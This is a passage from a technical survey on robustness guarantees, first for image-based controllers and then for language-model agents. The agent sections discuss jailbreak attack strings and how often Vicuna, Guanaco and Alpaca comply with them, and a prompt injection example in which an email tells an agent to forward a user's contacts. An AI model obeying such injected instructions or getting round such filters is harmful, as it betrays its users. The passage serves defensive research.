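An obstacle that covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the asphalt by 0.2 in each of the three colours changes the image by only 0.2 × √300 = 3.46. By this measure, the slightly brighter empty road is further from the original than the road with the obstacle. If the generator has learned only from empty roads, its closest match to the road with the obstacle may well be an empty road.

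*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) detects obstacles by comparing the original image with one in which a generative network has filled in patches of road, 200 pixels wide, from their surroundings. The network usually erases an obstacle that lies completely inside a patch, but it can redraw one that extends beyond the patch. If an obstacle is erased, a controller that received only the filled-in image would get an image of a clear road.

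Deletions can also result from how a repair network is trained. CycleGAN, which translates one kind of image into another, learns from two unmatched collections, such as photos of rainy and clear roads. Its training rewards outputs that resemble the second collection as a whole. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warn that this can add or remove signs of disease when sick patients are more common in one collection than the other. They advise doctors not to interpret the translated images directly. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes translated scans in which brain tumours appeared or vanished. Pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of images, was more stable but probably still invented some features.

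A rain remover could delete pedestrians for the same reason if its clear-weather collection contained fewer of them. Realistic output does not rule out such errors. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) finds that restoration models with higher perceptual quality hallucinate more, particularly when the images have many dimensions.

### A proof from averaging over noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee without knowing the set of normal images. Their method takes any classifier f, applies it to many noisy copies of the image, and returns the label that occurs most often. The noise changes each pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the noise level. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

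R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ(s) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of draws fall below 2.33.

The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the image, and an attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. We know only that f gives the winning label on a share p of the original cloud, so we have to assume that the other labels lie where the move raises their share the most. That is at the front of the cloud, in the direction of the move, because the moved cloud is densest there relative to the original. The formula comes from this worst case, in which f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the winning label behind it and another label in front.

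Along the direction of the move, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original centre, so that a share p of the cloud is behind it. After the move, it lies only σ × Φ⁻¹(p) − d ahead of the new centre. The share of copies with the winning label is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which exceeds one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

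With a noise level of 0.5 and a probability p of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. After a move of 0.5, at least 91% of the noisy copies still get the winning label, and after a move of 1.0, at least 63% do. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, which makes the certificate valid with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds for a photograph from the ImageNet collection.

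### What the denoiser contributes

Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. They add noise to the image, remove it with the diffusion model, classify the result, and repeat this many times. The table shows the share of ImageNet test images that each method both labelled correctly and certified at a given radius.

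| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of smoothing after the diffusion model. In the paper's comparison, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

The denoiser moves images back towards normal ones, but the proof does not depend on this. It holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A bad denoiser would lower p and therefore the radius, but the theorem would still hold. DiffPure also combines a denoiser with a classifier, but it has no certificate because it classifies one repaired image instead of estimating the vote over many.

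The certificate also does not guarantee that the winning label is correct. If the denoiser erases an obstacle from 99% of the noisy copies and the classifier then labels those copies "clear road", the method certifies that label with a radius of 1.16.

Carlini and colleagues observed the beginnings of this problem when their diffusion models, given strong noise, "hallucinated" content from other classes. They suggest this is why the gain at radius 3.0 was small. Removing all the noise in a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while using many steps with fresh noise gave sharp pictures of something else. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also describes errors that accumulate over repeated steps. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a deterministic procedure with many steps did better than a single step, so the fresh noise probably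 causes much of the problem.

### How little a radius of 1.16 covers

An invisible uniform brightening of 0.01 moves the image by 3.88, more than three times the certified radius of 1.16. The radius therefore covers uniform brightening only up to 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image. A radius of this size suits attacks meant to go unnoticed, but rain changes the image far more.

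Taking more samples hardly helps. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8 times the noise level, or 1.9 for a noise level of 0.5. Doubling the noise level to 1.0 raises the radius to 3.8, still just short of 3.88, and makes many pictures unrecognisable.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit is inherent in the approach. If we know only the probabilities of the labels, the set of changes that Gaussian noise can certify is exactly a ball, which extends equally far in every direction in pixel space. A change in the light moves all pixels together in one direction, so certifying it would require a set that extends far in that direction but can be narrow in others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other kinds of noise to certify sets of other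 shapes, but applying them to rain would still require describing its effect as such a set.

### Certifying a whole run

A controller receives a sequence of images, and its action at one step affects the next image. Certifying each action separately is possible, but the guarantee for the run is lost as soon as one step fails. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the run as a whole. Their controller adds fresh noise to every observation and acts on the result, without a vote. The attacker has one budget B for the entire run:

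√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where ε_t is the change to the observation at step t. If a run succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, it succeeds under any attack within the budget with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the formula for single images with B in place of d, but the earlier derivation doesn't directly apply. An attacker can observe how the noise affected the first few actions and adapt the later changes, so the attack no longer shifts a round cloud by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting cannot push the probability below this bound. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation, which reduces the problem to one bell curve again.

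"Success" can mean any outcome that can be checked at the end of a run, such as never having left the runway. The theorem doesn't require a model of the system. Perception errors depend on where the car goes, which in turn depends on earlier errors. The theorem avoids this circularity because p comes from complete runs, which already include the effects of the controller's actions. Like other probabilistic guarantees, this one holds only under the conditions of those runs.

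Suppose σ is 0.5, unattacked runs succeed 99% of the time whatever their length, and every observation changes by 0.05.

| Steps in the run | Budget needed | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 20% |

The budget suits brief attacks better than a lasting sensor shift, which affects every image.

Kumar and colleagues tested four simulated tasks. In Cartpole, the controller balances a pole using four measured quantities. In Mountain Car, it has up to 999 steps to drive a car to its destination, using the car's position and velocity. In the video games Pong and Freeway, it receives greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers ran each smoothed controller for 10,000 episodes and computed a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on its average reward under every possible attack. In Cartpole and Pong, this bound was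 higher than the reward undefended controllers achieved under one actual attack.

The smoothed controllers withstood the attacks in the experiment much better than the certificate guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too conservative or their attack too weak. They constructed a task in which an attacker achieves exactly the bound, so the formula cannot be tightened without further assumptions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead bounds the average total reward directly by optimisation.

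The Pong result applies to a single round of about 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates do not scale to the length of a full game. Even for a single round, a small change in brightness would be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening a Pong image by 0.01 moves it by 0.84, and doing so to 100 images requires a budget of 8.4. If the controller succeeds in 99% of runs without the change, guaranteeing success in half of all runs with it would require a noise level of 3.6, more than three times the difference between black and white.

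### Image repair in driving and robotics

Recent work on weather and lighting mostly reports success in experiments. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) place a real-time repair module between the camera and the controller of a simulated racing car, and test it under several visual corruptions. The module uses CycleGAN, or pix2pix where matched pairs of clean and corrupted images exist. To counter the weakness of pixel distance, they add a training objective that favours repaired images which keep what matters for control. This is sensible, but it does not bound the error on any particular image. CycleGAN's tendency to add and remove features also matters more in traffic than on an empty track.

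Seferian and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain*, remove rain from a vehicle's camera feed with a network that learned to separate fast-changing rain patterns from the slower-changing scene. They report notable improvements in steering accuracy in the CARLA simulator. Steering accuracy alone does not determine where the car ends up, because small errors can add up along the road.

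*Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) reports that removing rain from images raised the share of vehicles that a standard detector found from 54% to 90%. The detector still missed about one vehicle in ten, and the test did not include a control loop.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) reduces the effect of visual distractions on robot arms by editing camera images just before the model receives them. It keeps the edits minimal because current image-editing tools can introduce artefacts. The paper also describes an earlier method that paints familiar objects over unfamiliar ones. This makes the image easier for the network to handle, but the gripper still has to close around the real object, which may be wider than the painted one.

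### The condition for an end-to-end guarantee

For a proof about the physical system, the repaired image must still yield the true state within a bounded error. Let z be an image taken at state x, let p now stand for the perception map, and let Cx be the part of the state that the controller needs. The condition is

‖p(repair(z)) − Cx‖ ≤ E

for every state the system can reach and every image the camera may take there. E is the largest error the controller tolerates, such as the 1.3 metres in position for the taxiing aircraft of Sinha and colleagues. A blurred repair may satisfy the condition and a perfectly sharp one may violate it.

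Some corruptions make the condition impossible to meet because they give different states the same reading, as clipping does. Suppose heavy rain hides the centreline, so that two positions four metres apart give the same image. An estimate within 1.3 metres of one position is at least 2.7 metres from the other. A generative model may still draw a crisp centreline, but the image doesn't contain enough information to place it correctly.

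For small corruptions, the doubling bound could be used to prove a limit on the perception map's error after repair. Suppose the map's estimate changes by at most L per unit of pixel distance between any two images the generator can produce. If the generator can produce the clean image, and the map's error on that image is at most e, then the error after exact projection is at most e + 2 × L × c. This is the best formal argument for projection, because developers need to bound L only on the generator's images, not on every possible image. For the invisible brightening, however, 2c is already 7.76, more than twice the distance that the obstacle in the earlier example moved the image.

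Smoothing, which averages the output over noisy copies of the image, can give a similar bound without projection. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that limits how fast this average can change when the output is bounded. For a position estimate between −6 and 6 metres and a noise level of 0.5, the result allows the average to shift by up to 1.3 metres when the image changes by 0.14. Brightening every pixel by about 0.0004 would therefore void the guarantee, even if the estimate was perfect on the clean image.

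For weather, calibration is more realistic than either calculation. Sinha and colleagues' theorem makes no assumptions about the perception network, so engineers can treat the repair module and the network as one perception system, which they would calibrate in bad weather with the repair switched on. A good repair module would make perception faults rarer and let the aircraft keep moving through light rain, but the bound on missed faults would come from the calibrated monitor.

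The monitor should compute its anomaly score from the original image, or from the difference between the original and the repaired one. The repaired image looks normal by design, even when the position it shows is wrong.

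## Restricting and rewriting text for language-model agents

A language-model agent may receive text from a user, a web page or another program. Developers cannot easily measure how far this text is from the text they tested the agent on. With images, they can at least add up the differences between pixels.

The text an agent receives can shift because users bring new topics, languages or tasks, which is harmless, or because an attacker writes text to make the agent misbehave. Developers can sample ordinary requests and measure how often the agent fails on them, but no sample represents an attacker who adapts to the defence. A guarantee against attackers therefore has to cover every text in some set.

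### What text lacks

Many of the earlier proofs use a Lipschitz constant, which requires a distance under which nearby inputs call for similar actions. The number of changed words is not such a distance. "Delete all files except the backups" and "Delete all files including the backups" differ by one word, but the backups survive only under the first. Translating either instruction into Spanish changes almost every word but not the action it calls for. Developers could instead measure the distance between the embeddings that a network computes for two texts, but they would have to prove that texts with nearby embeddings call for similar actions.

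The proofs also need a bound on how much the input can change. The maker of a sensor can state its maximum error, but nobody can state a similar limit for an email from a stranger. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that attacks on text do not have to be invisible, because people don't usually check what a language model receives. In practice, only the length of text that the model accepts limits the attacker. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, to 513,000 model evaluations in their tests. It is not yet known whether anyone can prove that a successful attack requires some minimum amount of computation.

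Tubes and invariant sets also depend on a model of how the next input arises. An agent's next input might be a colleague's reply to an email the agent just sent, and no equation bounds the possible replies.

Finally, there are too many possible texts to cover with tests. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. Even if only twenty tokens could plausibly follow at each position, about 10²⁶ strings would remain. By comparison, the four-state reactor needed 6.4 million training points, and each of those also supported a guarantee for the states around it.

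One way to define a region of familiar text is to set a limit on perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest value in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter rejected at least 99% of prompts that contained attack strings, which were mostly gibberish. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions on average. A version that checks the text in short windows rejected about 9% of them on average, with a range of 2% to 16% depending on the model that computed the perplexity.

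The false alarms are cases of harmless shift, since an improbable instruction can still be legitimate. The way the threshold was chosen also lets every plainly worded harmful request pass. Like the density cut-offs for robots, perplexity therefore misses familiar inputs that can lead to harmful actions.

### Rewriting the prompt

Paraphrasing is the closest text equivalent of the image-repair methods. A second language model rewords each prompt before the agent receives it. Ideally, the rewording keeps the meaning of an ordinary instruction but changes the exact token sequence that an attack depends on.

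Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts for three small language models. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With attack text | With attack text, paraphrased | Without attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It hardly helped Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request even without an attack. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead. Projection can return an input to the normal range, but the controller still has to behave safely there.

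Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing could degrade agents' performance more than chatbots', because a command may contain a file path or an amount of money that has to stay exactly as written.

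A milder method keeps the words and changes only how they are split into tokens, for example by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". Moderate random splitting reduced the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that contained no attack text from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training works well only for text split in the usual way. If so, this method moves ordinary prompts out of the validated region.

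These results do not prove that the defence works. A proof would have to show that the rewriter turns every possible text into one on which the agent is known to behave safely, and that it preserves the meaning of legitimate requests. Nobody has established either property, and both are hard to prove for the same reasons that the agent is hard to verify, since the rewriter is also a learned model that accepts any text. Measured success against one attack is not a substitute for a proof, because attackers who know a defence can often design text that gets past it.

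As with image repair, calibrating on a sample of real requests could still give a probabilistic guarantee for harmless shift, but the guarantee could stop holding when users start writing in another language.

### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a worst-case guarantee that doesn't require measuring the distance between meanings. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The method applies the filter to the full prompt and to shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

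Suppose that the filter correctly labels a prompt P as harmful, and that an attacker appends m tokens to disguise it. Without being given m, the method checks the text with the last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to d tokens erased. If m is at most d, one of these versions is P itself, which the filter labels as harmful, so the method rejects the disguised prompt.

The argument holds for any added tokens. With d = 20, 21 checks (the full text and its 20 shortened versions) cover all 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token endings. There is no need to sample endings, because every attack leaves the original prompt intact.

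The same proof works when the attacker inserts tokens elsewhere, provided that the method tries every way of erasing them. For up to three tokens at arbitrary places in a received text of 30 tokens, the number of checks is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526.

The terms count the ways of erasing zero, one, two and three tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Checks for a text of 30 tokens |
|---|---|
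| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 411 |
| Up to 3, at any places | 4,526 |
| Up to 6, at any places | 768,212 |

An agent may read much longer texts. For a web page of 2,000 tokens, covering three tokens at arbitrary places would take about 1.3 billion checks.

### How good the filter has to be

By the theorem, if the filter catches a certain share of unmodified harmful prompts, erase-and-check catches at least the same share after any attack within the limit. Kumar and colleagues could therefore compute their certified rates by testing the filter on unmodified prompts, without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, which they trained for the task, caught all 120 prompts they had kept for testing. By Wilson's formula, that result is compatible with a true rate as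 low as about 97%.

These rates apply to prompts like those in the test collection. If the attacker rewords or translates the harmful request itself, the result is a new prompt, and the theorem helps only if the filter also catches the new prompt. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful prompt as future work. The certificate covers only the decision to reject, so an agent may still mishandle a text that passes.

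The method does not certify that safe prompts will pass. Erasing a word can turn a safe request into a harmful one, such as when "not" is removed from "Do not delete the archive". More checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts, and 4,526 checks would reject about 99%.

The measured results were much better than this calculation suggests. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT passed 98%. DistilBERT still passed 99.2% when the method erased up to six tokens at arbitrary places. It had been trained partly on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe. These runs took 28 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics processor, although the prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. The safe prompts were short questions written by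 ChatGPT, so requests from real users could cause more false alarms.

Randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, gives a weaker guarantee for prompts. If a prompt were rejected only when most of its shortened versions were flagged as harmful, erasing up to 20 tokens could certify against at most 10 added ones. Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when a single version is flagged because it certifies only that harmful prompts do not pass. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of attacks in tests by Kumar and colleagues, but this variant has no certificate.

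### Restricting what the text can decide

Another option is not to accept free text. A form with five fields and ten choices for each allows only 100,000 possible inputs, and developers can test all of them in about 28 hours at one second per test. If the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, testing every input amounts to a worst-case proof for its first action. Developers can do the same with a grammar that accepts only commands such as "move [object] to [place]", which allows 10,000 commands if there are 200 objects and 50 places.

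With a menu, users cannot ask for anything the designers left out. A menu also does little to restrict the input of an agent that must read emails or web pages, because those still contain free text.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, accepts free text but limits what it can influence. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, it divides the work among three components:

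- A planning model reads only the user's request, which the design trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot use any tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and calls the tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to a calendar. Following the plan, the agent searches the emails, has the quarantined model extract the date, and creates a calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, the agent does not forward them, because the planning model never receives the email and the plan has no step that forwards anything.

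Separating the models does not protect the values. If the plan sends a document to an address found in an email, a false address would send it to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy can block sending a document to anyone not permitted to read it.

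The resulting property holds for every possible text. An email cannot add a step to the plan, and a tool call runs only if the policy allows it. Like a safety filter, the design assumes nothing about how the network responds to unfamiliar input, so it doesn't depend on coverage or on a measure of distance between texts. It does assume that the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter and the labels are correct, and someone has written suitable policies.

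*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that writing plans in Python weakens the guarantee. In Python, an error can change which step runs next, and a program can inspect and alter itself. These features make plans hard to analyse before they run and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify plans in advance.

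*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents, with comparable task performance. Average performance can obscure which tasks the restriction rules out. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planning model cannot write the steps before anyone has read the email. The design also needs a policy for each sensitive tool and at least two model calls where one might have been enough.

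Benign shift can still cause mistakes. If the email about the dental appointment is in Finnish, the quarantined model may extract the wrong date, and the calendar entry will then be wrong. The policy will not block the entry, because the date has the right label. The proof for Cofer's taxiing aircraft had the same limitation. CaMeL limits the consequences of a misreading to the steps in the plan.

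### Filtering text as the model writes it

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply a safety filter to a language model, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. They use a function h that is positive for desirable text and negative for undesirable text. If x is the text so far, the filter allows a next token t only if

h(x followed by t) ≥ γ × h(x),

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. This is a control barrier function in discrete steps. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there after every allowed token. With γ = 0, the filter blocks only tokens that would make h negative. Higher values also block tokens that would make h fall too quickly.

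Suppose that h is now 0.6 and γ is 0.5, so the next value must be at least 0.3.

| Candidate token | Original probability | Next value of h | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.5 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 0.35 | 60% |
| C | 40% | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 10% | −0.2 | 0 |

In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that the rescaled probabilities in the last column are the smallest possible change from the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For any distribution Q that uses only allowed tokens, the divergence of Q from the original equals the divergence of Q from the rescaled probabilities, minus the logarithm of the allowed tokens' total original probability. The logarithm does not depend on Q, and the divergence from the rescaled probabilities is zero only if Q equals them.

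These proofs concern h but don't establish that h measures what it should. In the experiments, h came from RoBERTa, a network that classifies the sentiment of a text as positive, neutral or negative. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that building a function that perfectly separates desirable from undesirable text is hard. They add that the classifier learned from complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

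Their 2025 experiment shows how much two judges can disagree. The filter kept h positive while Llama 3 continued 50 openings from Reddit. Another language model then rated how positive and natural the results were.

| | Positiveness | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
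| γ = 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 | 0.548 |

For most settings, the second judge's positiveness scores rose only modestly. The two judges' scores may measure somewhat different things, and a guarantee about one does not apply to the other. At γ = 1, where h is not allowed to fall, one text satisfied the filter's condition but was hardly English, ending in a string of cheerful hashtags.

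The induction also requires at least one allowed token at every step. At γ = 1, the filter rejected about 350 tokens for each one it added, so allowed tokens were rare. The 2024 experiment suggested that a moderate setting causes fewer rejections than blocking every token that makes h negative. In the later table, this is true at γ = 0.2 but not at γ = 0.4 or 0.8.

Checking each token separately can be too strict. "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" ends positively, but a filter might stop it at "clumsy". Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a version that generates three tokens at a time and checks only the result. Its outputs were all positive according to h. A method that picks the better of two candidates without a hard limit produced non-positive text 30% of the time.

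The filter can also counter harmless shift. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* (Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka) uses it to keep a chatbot on a given subject, for instance in education or specialised advice. Another successor, *RBCBF*, can revise earlier tokens, because risk may build up over many tokens before a violation appears.

### Proofs about an idealised language model

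Some researchers apply barrier functions inside the language model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the network's internal activations as the state and uses learned safety classifiers as barriers. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* describes a language model with continuous-time equations. It proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function.

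*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to a similar model. Let h be the distance between a toxicity score and its permitted maximum. If h starts at 0.3 and the target margin is 0.2, the paper's theorem ensures that h never falls below 0.2. If h starts at 0.1, below the target but above a smaller hard limit, it never falls below 0.1 and recovers towards 0.2.

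The theorem requires a smooth classifier, but many real classifiers are not smooth. The filter can use a smooth substitute if the difference between the two classifiers' scores is known to be bounded. For example, if the scores differ by at most 0.05 and the filter maintains a margin of 0.15 for the substitute, the real classifier has a margin of at least 0.10.

A larger gap lies between the equations and real language models, because the equations leave out separate layers, numerical rounding and the random choice of tokens. They also assume that the controller can change the first token's internal representation continuously and without limit. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to these equations and the toxicity score, not to the behaviour of a language model in use.

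### Judging actions by their consequences

Toxicity and sentiment are properties of text, but an agent can do harm with polite commands. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore defines failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. Its safe set contains every internal state of the agent from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. This definition is exact and uses the same kind of value function as the latent safety filters for robots. However, it assumes that each internal state corresponds to one state of the world, although a text description may fit several.

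Computing this set exactly is impractical, so ReGuard, a small language model, learns to approximate it through reinforcement learning in a simulator. It predicts whether a proposed action will lead to unavoidable failure and, if so, suggests a replacement. The replacement matters because refusing to act in a moving car does not keep it safe.

In one test, a written description gives a simulated car's position and the obstacles around it, and a multiple-choice answer selects a steering command from a fixed menu of three. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to the true state failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4%.

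ReGuard's learned safety predictions were too optimistic. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempts failed. The induction argument for safety filters holds only if this figure is 100%, so the exact definition of the safe set gives no guarantee for the trained model.

The driving test also involved a harmless task shift. LlamaGuard, a widely used filter for harmful text, did not fit the new task, so Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent model on driving data. It learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, but not whether a crash would become unavoidable. Even with a separate recovery policy, it often warned of a crash too late. Kang's example of the drone and the tree shows the same weakness.

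In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o without special training. By Wilson's formula, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 53%.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The road and car were the same in both cases, but the effect of the advice depended on the driver.

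Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and that many areas where agents work lack one. They also trained each filter for a fixed definition of failure, and they leave it to future work to build filters that can adapt to a new definition during use.
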